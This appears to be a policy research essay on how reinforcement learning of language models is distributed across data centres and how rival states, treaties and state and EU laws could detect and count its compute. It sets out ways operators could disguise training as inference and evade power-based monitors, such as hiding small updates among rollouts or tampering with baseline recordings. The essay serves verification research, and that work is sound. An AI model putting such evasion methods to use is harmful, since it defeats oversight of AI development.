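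The rollouts in this loop are customers' own sessions, so generating their tokens is both test-time compute and training-time inference. If a model has 32 billion active parameters, as Composer 2 does, and each cycle trains on 5 billion tokens, one cycle takes about 10²¹ FLOP at 6 FLOP per parameter per token. That is about 1/3,000 of the compute needed to pretrain such a model on 15 trillion tokens. A year of five-hour cycles would add about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than half of the pretraining compute, and a count fixed on the day of release would include none of it.

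In the remaining case, one company does RL on another's open base model. Cursor trained Composer 2 from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives Composer 2 a score of 61.3% on Cursor's internal test, compared with 36.0% for Kimi K2.5 and 63.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The gain was smaller on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public programming test, where the score rose from 65.1% to 73.7%. The difference between the two gains is probably partly because Cursor trained the model for the kind of work its own test measures.

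Cursor built Composer 2.5 from the same checkpoint. Cursor's own work accounts for 85% of that model's compute, and Build Fast with AI, a website that reviews AI products, splits the other 15% equally between Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5. If those are shares of FLOP, and Moonshot AI pretrained Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion tokens, K2 took 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the whole lineage took 3.8 × 10²⁵. Each of Moonshot AI's two stages would then fall below 10²⁵ FLOP, while the finished model's total would be nearly four times that figure. The website is a weak source and doesn't state the unit of the split. If the unit is money or chip-hours, the lineage used fewer operations.

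If inherited compute counts, then on the same assumptions anybody who downloads Kimi K2.5 and fine-tunes it over a weekend has a model trained with almost 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For a state watching a rival, the useful number is how much compute the rival added, because everyone already knows that the base model is available. The inherited compute still matters for judging what the finished model can do, so a sensible count would record the two separately and add them only at the end.

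Repeated rounds of RL do not always help much. For *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), also at Prime Intellect, did RL on Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which had already had a lot of RL. Training was less stable than with another model built on the same Qwen 2.5 base, and they suspected that the earlier RL was the cause. Their model scored 78.8% on AIME 2024, against 76.6% for QwQ-32B, and 64.9% against 64.8% on AIME 2025, but it got slightly worse at following instructions. Cursor had more success with Composer 1.5, where a twentyfold increase in RL raised the score on Cursor's test from 38.0% to 44.2%.

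### Why pretraining stays together and rollouts need not

Thousands of chips pretrain a model in lockstep. A large model does not fit on one chip, so chips holding different pieces of it exchange intermediate results many times per step. At the end of the step, chips working on different texts must combine their proposed parameter changes, called gradients, before any of them can go on. For a model with a trillion parameters in 16-bit numbers, one set of gradients is 2 terabytes. If two sites each trained a full copy and exchanged gradients every ten seconds, each would have to send 1.6 terabits per second. Distance also adds delay, often 20 milliseconds or more between regions according to NVIDIA, and the chips may sit idle during that time.

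Developers with enough money can build such links. Lockwood, in public notes on multi-site training, records that OpenAI confirmed using several clusters for GPT-4.5 and that Microsoft advertises up to 400 terabits per second between its data centres. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, call Google the "master of multi-datacenter-training". Other training methods need less communication because they exchange updates less often. One, DiLoCo, cuts the traffic of pretraining by up to a factor of 100, as Jaghouar and colleagues note, though they expect communication to become the bottleneck again as models grow. Even a large pretraining run can therefore be spread over several sites, but this takes either exceptional links or a different training method.

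Rollouts are much easier to separate, because each group of chips can run its own copy of the model, generating and scoring attempts at problems without communicating with other groups. Patel and Kourabi report that at least one laboratory already generates synthetic data on its customer-serving clusters at quiet hours, when chips it needs for peak demand would otherwise be idle.

Simple RL software wastes this freedom, because it alternates between generating and training. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing*, a survey of 16 open RL libraries, notes that one batch of long rollouts on a 32-billion-parameter model can take hours while the training chips do nothing. The libraries converged on asynchronous RL, which runs both jobs at once on separate chips:

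1. The rollout chips generate attempts with the latest parameters they have and put them in a buffer.
2. The trainer takes a batch from the buffer, updates the parameters and publishes a new version.
3. The rollout chips load the new version when it arrives, in some systems halfway through an attempt, and carry on.

Senghaas and colleagues found that each step took more than twice as long when the model wasn't updated in the middle of attempts. The drawback of these updates is that the trainer learns from attempts written by slightly older versions of the model, a problem called staleness. For each token, they compare the probability the current model gives it with the probability the older one gave it, and they ignore the token if the ratio is below 0.5 or above 5. They also discard any attempt if more than eight versions of the model wrote parts of it.

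### What has to travel

The main traffic in multi-site RL is the new parameters sent out after each step. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up about 1,100 gigabytes. Transferring that much data within a single cluster is manageable. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI has updated a model of that size across thousands of chips in about 20 seconds. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) still treats the transfer as critical, because in ordinary systems both training and generation stop while it happens.

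Between regions, developers send only what has changed. RL moves each parameter very slightly, and the rollout chips use rounded numbers, so most parameters still round to the same value after a step. Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* reports that more than 98% stay identical between versions. For a 1,024-gibibyte model, its average update was 20.3 gibibytes, which cut traffic by about 94% even counting occasional full copies. Fireworks AI sells the service, but its customer Cursor reports even smaller updates for Composer 2, "a handful of gigabytes". *RL over Commodity Networks* (2026) describes a similar system that passes updates through relays in several regions while rollouts continue.

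The saving from sending only changed values depends on how the developer trains. *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) looks at adapters, small sets of extra parameters that a developer trains while leaving the model itself unchanged. About 61% of an adapter's values changed at each update, so sending only the changes saved just 16%. Adapters are so small that the limited saving hardly matters for traffic.

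Rollouts come back as text, scores and usually the probability of each token. Some systems also return a record of which experts the model used. Experts are blocks of parameters, and a large model activates only a few of them for each token. Cursor's trainer has to use the same experts as the chips that generated the rollout. For a model that uses 8 experts in each of 60 layers, the record takes up about a kilobyte per token, far more than the text.

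The estimates below are for a trillion-parameter model with INTELLECT-3's step length of about 25 minutes and its batch size of 4,096 rollouts of at most 65,536 tokens each. Sizes are before any further compression.

| What moves in one step | Size | Average link speed needed |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters, to each site | 1,100 GB | 5.9 gigabits per second |
| Changed parameters only, to each site | 22 GB | 0.12 gigabits per second |
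| Text and token probabilities, from all sites | up to 2 GB | 0.01 gigabits per second |
| Record of experts used, from all sites | up to 260 GB | 1.4 gigabits per second |

Even the largest of these is less than 0.5% of the 1.6 terabits per second in the pretraining example. When updates are compressed, the expert records sent back may use the most bandwidth, more than the parameters sent out.

### The public demonstrations

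Prime Intellect ran INTELLECT-2 in the spring of 2025 as an open experiment that anyone with suitable chips could join. A central cluster did the training, and volunteers around the world generated the rollouts over the public internet. Because the volunteers were strangers, validators checked a sample of their work to confirm they had used the right model. Each new 62-gigabyte version of the model took an average of 14 minutes to reach the volunteers, at about 590 megabits per second. The runs took two weeks.

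Its successor, INTELLECT-3, is a bigger model, but Prime Intellect trained it on a single cluster of 512 Nvidia H200 chips, starting from an open base model by the Chinese company Z.ai. The setup again separates training from rollouts. Senghaas and colleagues say that this design extends to several clusters, but they did not test that. INTELLECT-3 scored 90.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 84.6% for Z.ai's own post-trained version of the same base.

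The strongest demonstration is a commercial model, Cursor's Composer 2, which was trained on chips in three regions, with rollouts in the United States and Europe. After every training step, Cursor uploaded the model's changes to ordinary cloud storage. Each rollout cluster downloaded them and rebuilt the model without a direct connection to the trainer. The simulated software projects that the model worked on ran on ordinary processors in four regions. Training continued when some of these services failed.

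| Project | Model size | Sites | Hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2, 2025 | 32 billion parameters | one trainer, volunteers worldwide | mixed, including single H100 servers | slightly better than its base at mathematics and programming |
| INTELLECT-3, 2025 | 106 billion, 12 billion active | one | 512 H200s | 6 points above Z.ai's version on AIME 2024 |
| Composer 2, 2026 | 1.04 trillion, 32 billion active | three chip regions | number not published | 25 points above its base on Cursor's own test |

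Prime Intellect's projects are far below frontier scale. If a single INTELLECT-2 run had filled the two weeks, with answers of about 6,000 tokens, it would have taken around 10²² FLOP, thousands of times less than the 2 × 10²⁵ to 9 × 10²⁵ estimated for Grok 4's RL. INTELLECT-3's 512 chips supplied at most 750,000 chip-hours in two months, including fine-tuning and trial runs, compared with perhaps 123 million for Grok 4's RL. Composer 2 is much closer to the frontier in model size and performance, but Cursor has not published the compute used to train it. The estimate for Composer 2.5 is too imprecise to show whether multi-site RL has reached 10²⁵ FLOP.

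### What limits the spread

Slow links and stale parameters are one problem, since a slow link makes every rollout older. Roughly:

versions behind ≈ (time to send parameters + time to collect a batch) ÷ time per training step

In INTELLECT-2's main run, sending the parameters took 14 minutes, collecting a batch of rollouts took 29 and a training step took 21. Those times imply a delay of about two versions, and the project did use parameters two steps old. Sending a full trillion-parameter model over the same connection would take about four hours and put the rollouts 13 versions behind, exceeding the limit of eight set by Senghaas and colleagues. Sending only the changes would take five minutes and bring the delay back under two versions. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Jaghouar and colleagues found no loss with delays of up to four steps. Nobody has published a similar test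 on a frontier model. Long tasks increase the delay, since the parameters used for a rollout that takes hours may be several versions old before it ends.

Each site also has to hold the whole model. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model would fill the memory of a server with eight H200 GPUs and leave no room for the working data of long texts, so a site needs about sixteen GPUs. Storing the parameters in 4-bit numbers nearly halves that number. Home computers therefore can't hold the largest models, but even a small data centre can.

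The trainer remains hard to divide between sites. Jiang (2026), in *Taking Reinforcement Learning Cross Datacenter*, recommends keeping it on fast links and moving only the rollouts to wherever chips are free. For INTELLECT-3's RL, Prime Intellect gave 16 servers to the trainer and 44 to rollouts, so nearly three-quarters of the chips could have been elsewhere. But training on a token takes three times as many operations as generating it, so the trainer performs about three-quarters of the operations if the developer keeps most of its rollouts. If the rollouts ran elsewhere, a count at the training site alone would then miss most of the chips but only about a quarter of the FLOP. The missed share of FLOP grows as the developer discards more rollouts, and reaches half if it keeps one token in three.

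Frontier-scale RL therefore still needs a large cluster at one site. For an RL phase of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the trainer's share is about 3.8 × 10²⁵. At 20% utilisation, that takes about 53 million H100-hours, or about 24,000 tightly linked chips for three months. Spread over a year, the same work takes about 6,000 chips. At INTELLECT-3's ratio, the three-month run would need another 67,000 chips for rollouts, which could be spread across any number of sites. Jaghouar and colleagues suggest that developers could eventually divide the trainer too, by training several copies on different subjects and merging them, but they list this as future work.

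## What a rival state could observe

A law can require a developer to report its compute, but a government trying to deter a rival has to rely on what it can find out itself. The frontier-scale reinforcement learning (RL) phase in the example above took about 90,000 chips, most of which could be almost anywhere. The government might well find many of these chips, but it would have much more trouble learning what they were being used for.

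### What each kind of evidence reveals

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for MIRI that depends on locating nearly all the world's AI chips. They rated each method of finding chips by the size of cluster it works for, measured in H100-equivalents (a cluster's total peak speed divided by that of one Nvidia H100).

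One assessment rates satellite images as very useful for sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, somewhat useful at 1,000 and no help at 100. Large data centres cover a lot of ground, have their own electrical substations and give off heat that thermal cameras pick up. From this an analyst can estimate the number of chips and see when a site starts operating, but not what the chips are computing.

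Electricity use is an outside observer's best guide to chip-hours because it shows whether the chips are running. An H100 draws 700 watts, and a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses about as much power as a small city. Supplying that power takes transmission lines, which are visible even in public satellite images. A government could hide a data centre inside a plant that already uses that much power, such as an aluminium smelter, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every smelter.

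Chip purchases give the best estimate of a state's total compute. Manufacturers and server makers know whom they sold to, and even a classified programme has probably bought its chips through a traceable channel. Smuggling leaves some chips uncounted, and Scher and colleagues estimate that number at between 100,000 and 1 million H100s in China alone. Sales records also don't show whether the buyer has switched the chips on.

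Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write in *Superintelligence Strategy* that spying on most AI companies takes only an undiscovered flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, the office messaging program. A spy who read a company's job records and staff messages would learn which base model a team is training, by what method and on how many chips. Staff can reveal the same things if their jobs give them access. A researcher knows whether a big RL run is under way, while a cooling engineer knows only about the building. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful for every cluster size except the smallest, and interviews as somewhat useful.

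| Evidence | Number of chips | Chip-hours | Kind of work | Which model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and thermal images | roughly, at large sites | start date and rough activity | no | no |
| Electricity use | roughly, at large sites | roughly | only with a fast meter at the site | no |
| Chip purchases | yes, apart from smuggling | no | no | no |
| Cyber espionage | yes | yes, from job records | yes | yes |
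| Human sources | sometimes | sometimes | yes, from researchers | yes, from researchers |

None of these sources measures FLOP. Suppose images and grid data suggest that a site has drawn 100 megawatts for 90 days. If servers, networking and cooling double the 700 watts each H100 draws, the site has about 70,000 chips and has used about 150 million chip-hours. At Denain and Wu's utilisation ranges, that could be 8 × 10²⁵ to 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining, or 2.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP of RL. The chips could also have spent the whole time answering customers and done no training. The images and grid data therefore can't show whether the site has crossed a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Stolen records may include a FLOP figure, but it is the developer's own count, under whatever rule it uses. A government that suspects a leak can also plant false records.

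### Why reinforcement learning can pass for customer service

During RL, most of the chips run the model to generate text, as chips serving customers do. Sometimes the same chips do both jobs, as at Cursor, which trains on its customers' sessions.

A steady power draw is weak evidence that a site is running RL. An observer might expect a site that serves customers to draw less power at night, while rollouts can run around the clock. But any operator with expensive chips wants to keep them busy during quiet hours, and there is plenty of ordinary work to run then, such as processing documents in bulk.

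Frequent parameter updates are a better clue that chips are running rollouts. Rollout chips load an updated model after every training step, whereas a model in public use may stay fixed for weeks. But an update of a few gigabytes would be hard to pick out of a data centre's encrypted traffic. Frequent updates also don't rule out public use, since Cursor updates the model its customers use as often as every five hours.

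The trainer behaves differently from a service that runs a model for customers, because it runs backward passes and its chips exchange gradients. But a rival that could classify every chip correctly would still label nearly three-quarters of the chips used to train INTELLECT-3 as inference, because they were running inference.

A rival state could learn even less from observing test-time compute. A thousand AI agents writing software for paying customers use the same chips in the same way as a thousand agents improving an AI company's next model. Only the instructions and output differ, so the rival state would have to read them to tell the two apart.

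### The dispute over deterrence by sabotage

MIRI's most damaging argument against Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is that it is circular. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. But the threat only works if the threatening state can already tell when a rival crosses a red line, and MIRI doubts that it can do so without inspections. A state could avoid this problem by threatening assets unrelated to dangerous AI, but MIRI calls this a kind of blackmail that rivals would have reason to resist.

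RL makes AI development harder for a rival state to monitor. MIRI notes that a model's abilities can grow greatly after training, through post-training and software that lets the model use tools, in ways its developers do not foresee. A foreign government that watched the pretraining run would therefore have to keep watching afterwards. The gains can also come in steps too small to justify an attack. A developer that does three rounds of RL on one base model, each smaller than the original run, never gives its rival an obvious moment to act. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, similarly argues that AI development has no event as unmistakable as a missile launch is in nuclear deterrence. It adds that a rival may be unable to judge how dangerous a project is, even if the project is in the open.

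Jason Ross Arnold writes in AI Frontiers that visible evidence can mislead in both directions. If China stockpiled chips for a nationwide cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a race to superintelligence. If a Chinese company found a much better algorithm, American intelligence might notice nothing. His example is DeepSeek's R1, which surprised senior American officials. R1-Zero's RL run used only 512 chips. At that size, Scher and colleagues expect power data to be no help and satellites to help a little at best.

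Arnold also notes that spying to check on a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from stealing secrets to get ahead. This matters especially for RL, because satellites and sales records cannot identify it, so a state has to spy inside the company to learn about it. Deterrence therefore requires more espionage as RL contributes more to AI progress. Arnold thinks the United States is worse placed than China to do this spying, because American companies were still careless about security in 2025 and Chinese companies work under a state that watches its own citizens closely.

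Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the risk of conflict, but they blame that risk on the race to superintelligence. In their view, intelligence agencies will spy on rival AI projects and prepare to disrupt them whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, and MAIM adds agreed steps of escalation, talks about red lines and, in time, inspections. Their preferred red line is a fleet of automated AI researchers, which in most projections would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to react. The fleet would also need billions of dollars' worth of chips in buildings too large and hot to bury easily.

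On this view, a state can ask about a suspicious cluster, apply mild pressure and watch the response, without having to identify RL from a photograph. A state that ignores every request and fortifies its data centres has revealed something about its intentions, whatever its chips are doing. This is a good answer to the objection that deterrence needs a precise line, and it works as well for RL as for pretraining. It is less convincing for the fleet of AI researchers. A rival could see the chips, but a company selling programming agents to millions of customers would need a similar fleet.

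The reply also depends on chips staying concentrated, which RL makes less necessary. A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article suggested that if AI development came to need less centralised compute, states that valued the balance could agree to centralise it anyway and disclose its amount, location and use, though this would require a treaty.

### Monitored sites and the 16-chip rule

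Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would require every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared site open to inspection. Each government would have 120 days to find and register its clusters. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or they work together on a job over a network.

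The limit of 16 H100s would keep a small cluster from doing much. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and at 50% utilisation they would need two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the most the draft allows for a training run. But such a low limit would be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues think finding a site with 10,000 chips is fairly easy, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100.

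Dispersed RL would make the definition of a cluster harder to apply. A site needs about 16 of Nvidia's H200 chips to hold a trillion-parameter model, and an H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the site would be exactly at the limit and therefore exempt. Its link would also be slow enough to be exempt, since even receiving the whole model after every step takes only about 6 gigabits per second. A network of these sites would therefore break the rule only because its chips work together, which an inspector could not tell by looking at a single site.

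Size still limits this kind of evasion. Spreading the 67,000 rollout chips of the frontier-scale example over sites of 16 would take about 4,200 sites, and so many people would know about them that the secret would be unlikely to last. A run with R1-Zero's 512 chips would take only 32 sites. Its trainer would still need a larger site, because a model of that size in 16-bit numbers does not fit in the memory of 16 H100s, even without the extra data that training needs. Under the draft, the best chance of catching a small RL programme is therefore to find the trainer.

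At declared sites, operators could keep running existing models but not train large new ones. Inspectors would have cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and eventually security features built into the chips. They could also rerun some of the operator's declared work to check the declaration. If inspectors could not establish what a site's chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

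RL does not fit neatly into the division between training and inference because it involves both. The draft treats RL as training because it changes a model's parameters, but a site that only produces rollouts does not change any parameters. Scher and colleagues suggest slow cables between chips as one safeguard, since 2025 training methods need far more bandwidth than inference. Slow cables would stop a site from pretraining a large model and probably from acting as an RL trainer, but they would hardly hinder rollouts. Rerunning the work would confirm that the declared model produced the declared text, but it would not reveal that someone else planned to train on that text.

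Inspectors could close part of this gap by checking whether a model's parameters change, as well as what computation the site is running. A site that claims to serve an existing model should still be running the same parameters a week later, while a site producing rollouts for RL would keep receiving new ones. This check would not detect a fixed model writing synthetic data to train its successor, as in iterated distillation and amplification. It would also require rules about how often a company may update a product and give inspectors a reason to ask where the generated text goes.

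Scher and colleagues concede that it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than to verify that an existing one is not being used at test time for dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence. In August 2025 they thought this tolerable because the models of the time did not seem able to advance such research much. That assumption has weakened now that AI-driven work takes up part of Anthropic's research compute. They also acknowledge that once a model can cause catastrophic harm merely by running, a treaty has to control inference too, which would be more intrusive.

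### How well tests tell training from inference

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, measured how reliably an inspector could tell training from inference using nine readings that Nvidia chips already report once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models and trained a classifier to label each run. It caught 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. They then spent five rounds devising disguises and improving the classifier against them. On types of disguise it had not seen, including some designed with knowledge of its weaknesses, its average accuracy was 92.2%. The method assumes that the operator cannot falsify the readings, but preventing that would take secure hardware that today's chips lack.

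In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured power use from outside the chip. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 and recorded the current for five seconds at a time. Their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on language models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was a short, deep dip in power when the chip updated the model's parameters.

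The disguise that worked best in both studies looks a lot like RL. The operator trains only an adapter and hides the brief updates in long stretches of inference. Gargiulo and Kulp caught this 48 to 88% of the time with a program trained on other disguises, and at least 98% of the time after adding a rule for detecting the dip. Their four methods of hiding cut training speed by 28 to 69%. An RL developer who mixes rollouts with small updates would avoid this slowdown, because the inference is already part of RL training.

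Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current of an H200 doing only permitted work and raised an alarm whenever the current later looked different. This caught all 188 episodes of training that he had hidden among inference, after a median of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If that rate held for every chip at a site with 10,000 of them, inspectors would get more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. However, one false alarm is too few to establish a rate, and inspectors could make the alarm less sensitive. The method also depends on the original recording containing only permitted work. When Kimpson slipped 18 five-second samples of training into the 340 that set the alarm level, the alarm missed every sample of one hidden run.

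An inspector who is not allowed near the chips might still detect training by metering the whole site's power supply. In large-scale training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power rises and falls in a regular pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested a method for finding this pattern on simulated data. The method detected it in at least 96% of five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1% of recordings without it. The most effective way to hide the pattern was to vary the amount of work in each step, which evaded detection in up to 73% of recordings. Over a full day, however, the method still detected 87% of such runs, and in a small experiment, varying the work nearly doubled the compute needed to reach the same result.

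| Study | What it measured | Main result | Hardest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | readings from nine models of chip | 98.9% of training caught, 3.06% false alarms | about 43% accuracy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | current into one H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% caught, at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson | current into one H200, compared with permitted work | at least 99.9% of training samples caught, up to 0.6% false alarms | nothing caught after tampering with the recording |
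| Kimpson and colleagues | simulated power of a whole site | at least 96% of recordings caught, 1% false alarms | 27% of recordings, 87% of runs over a day |

None of these studies includes RL, and two of the signals they rely on may be weaker there. INTELLECT-3's trainer updated the model about once every 25 minutes, so only about one in 300 five-second recordings would contain an update. The site-wide beat comes from chips working in lockstep. An RL trainer might still produce one, because its chips exchange data within each step, but a site that only generates rollouts would not. Kimpson and colleagues also warn that legitimate inference done in large batches, such as bulk testing of a model, may have a rhythm like training's.

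These tests also need an agreement, or at least very good access. The site-wide method needs readings at least twice a second from a meter that the operator does not control, which satellites cannot provide. An operator could also put large batteries between the chips and the meter to smooth out the beat. Some sites may install them anyway to protect the electricity grid.

### Missing a programme or attacking a service

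A state that may respond with sabotage can miss a dispersed RL programme or attack an ordinary service by mistake. If it uses a test as accurate as Rahman and Tajdari's to monitor 100 data centres, one of which is training a dangerous model, it should expect about four alarms, only one of them real.

Whether to act on an alarm depends on the costs. If p is the chance that the alarm is real, M the cost of ignoring a real programme and F the cost of attacking an innocent site, sabotage looks worthwhile when:

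p > F / (F + M)

If a mistaken attack and a missed programme would be equally costly, the state should attack only when it is more than 50% sure, so a one-in-four alarm is not enough. If it thinks a missed programme would be ten times worse, it should act at anything above 9%, and would attack all four sites. Governments that believe superintelligence means permanent domination by a rival would set M, the cost of a missed programme, very high. Each side could then strike first on poor evidence because waiting seems worse, which is the spiral Arnold fears.

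Repeating the test would help only if the second error were independent of the first. If so, a second test with the same error rate would leave about one false alarm for every ten real ones. But a data centre that set off the alarm because it runs batch inference will probably set it off again tomorrow. Evidence of a different kind, such as an informant on the research staff, is much more useful than repeating the measurement.

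RL makes both missed programmes and false alarms more likely. A site that only produces rollouts would pass the test, so a rival state might not notice the real programme. If the state responded by treating every large inference site as suspect, it would suspect many sites that were not part of such a programme.

An undetected programme is most dangerous if it starts from a downloaded model or from a base below the threshold, because the observing state has had no earlier warning. A rival can make such a programme harder to see by training for longer on fewer chips. Three months of training takes a trainer of about 24,000 chips, which satellites can easily detect. Spreading the same work over a year takes about 6,000, the size at which Scher and colleagues start to become less confident in satellite detection.

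The two errors matter much less if a state responds to an alarm with questions before it turns to sabotage. A mistaken request for an inspection leads to an awkward visit and perhaps the loss of some trade secrets, so a state can tolerate several for every real programme it finds. Hendrycks and Khoja's escalation ladder and the treaty's challenge inspections would both allow a state to ask first. A refusal would be some evidence of guilt, though an innocent company with valuable secrets might also refuse.

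## How existing rules and one draft treaty count compute

Even with full access to a rival's data centre and job records, an inspector would need a rule for which compute to count. Of the main compute thresholds now in force, California's counts reinforcement learning (RL) as well as pretraining, and the EU's counts both plus some of the compute used to produce the training data. A trigger that counts only one pretraining run would leave out RL, as premise 3 states. MIRI's draft treaty, the only one of these texts written for use between states, comes closest to that trigger because it applies its limits to each run separately.

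An invented model makes the rules easier to compare. Its developer uses:

- 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on pretraining
- 2 × 10²⁵ on each of three rounds of RL, rollouts included, with each round continuing from the last
- 10²⁵ on running a larger teacher model to write private training text
- 5 × 10²⁴ on training the reward models that score the rollouts
- 2 × 10²⁶ on training the teacher

Pretraining alone comes to 5 × 10²⁵, and everything together to 3.25 × 10²⁶.

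### The American order of 2023

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it did not list the phases that counted toward the total. The invented model's pretraining uses half that many operations, and pretraining and RL together use 10% more than the threshold. The model could therefore have been above or below the threshold, depending on whether RL counted.

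President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so nobody has to settle the question. The closest current federal rule has no FLOP figure. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026), Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 that lets companies volunteer to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the text of that order, has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyberattack capabilities.

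### Three states with one counting clause

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and keeps the 10²⁶ figure. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the act in a database of AI laws, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The total must include the first training run and any fine-tuning, RL or "other material modifications" the developer carries out afterwards.

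The invented model's total is therefore 5 × 10²⁵ plus three times 2 × 10²⁵, or 1.1 × 10²⁶. It passes the threshold halfway through the third round of RL, but its developer may come under the law much sooner. A frontier developer is anyone who has started training a model and has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. A company qualifies when pretraining begins if it plans all three rounds in advance, or when it commits to the third round if it decides on each one only after seeing the results of the last.

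The total is close enough to the threshold that whether rollouts are counted could decide if the model crosses it. Generating rollouts takes roughly a quarter of RL compute. A developer who excluded that quarter would count 4.5 × 10²⁵ for RL and 9.5 × 10²⁵ for the model, just under the threshold. The clause covers "computing for" reinforcement learning, which favours including rollouts, but it does not mention them.

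It also does not mention synthetic data, teachers or reward models. The total "shall include" the listed phases, so the list is a minimum, and a regulator could argue for adding the compute for synthetic data and reward models, which would bring the total to 1.25 × 10²⁶. This model is over the threshold with or without that extra compute.

Two other arrangements of the same compute could keep a model outside the law. If each of the three rounds of RL starts from the base model instead of from the previous round's model, each resulting model has a total of 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP and none is a frontier model. If one company releases a base model pretrained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another adds 2 × 10²⁵ of RL, the resulting model has a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ but may have no frontier developer. On the plainest reading, a frontier developer must have used the required compute itself, and neither company did.

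New York's first definition was broader. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, originally covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and models distilled from them using more than $5 million worth of compute, as the law firm Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law* explains. A distilled model could therefore have been covered even if its own training took fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

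Legislators removed that part when they rewrote the act with a bill introduced in January 2026, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The lawyers Pozza, Scott and White note that the change brought key definitions into line with California's. The current text, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), uses California's counting clause almost word for word and has no provision for distilled models.

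Illinois followed when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* lists the same 10²⁶ threshold and the same phases. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so only California's is in force in December 2026. New York opened registration for developers on 10 November, as Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported. A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

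The federal government may still try to override all three. A White House order of December 2025 told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting standard that would displace state laws. In *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), Crowell & Moring doubts that such a standard would survive a court challenge unless Congress clearly delegated the power. The firm also reports that only a handful of models exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2026, and that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

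California must also review its definition every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The state's Department of Technology must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify it. The second criterion is hard to meet under the counting clause, because an outsider can at least estimate a large pretraining run from a site's size and power use but has little chance of measuring the RL that came after it.

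These laws have a more basic limit for a state worried about a rival government. Under New York's law, only individuals, companies and other nongovernmental organisations can be frontier developers, so a government's own AI project would not count as one, however much compute it used.

### What the EU adds up

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, 10²⁵ FLOP, for the "cumulative" compute used for training. The act itself gives only examples of what that covers: pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the general rule, which is to count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

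The annex on counting does not mention reinforcement learning, but RL changes the model's parameters, and compute that contributes directly to parameter updates always counts. Rollouts fit the rule for synthetic data that is not public. Under that rule, a provider (the company that puts a model on the EU market) must count the compute used to generate all samples, including those it discards. In the Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute for all 100.

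The Commission leaves out several other kinds of compute:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave
- experiments that helped only by teaching the researchers something, including failed attempts at synthetic data
- training the teacher of a distilled model
- training reward models and other auxiliary models
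- repeating calculations to save memory

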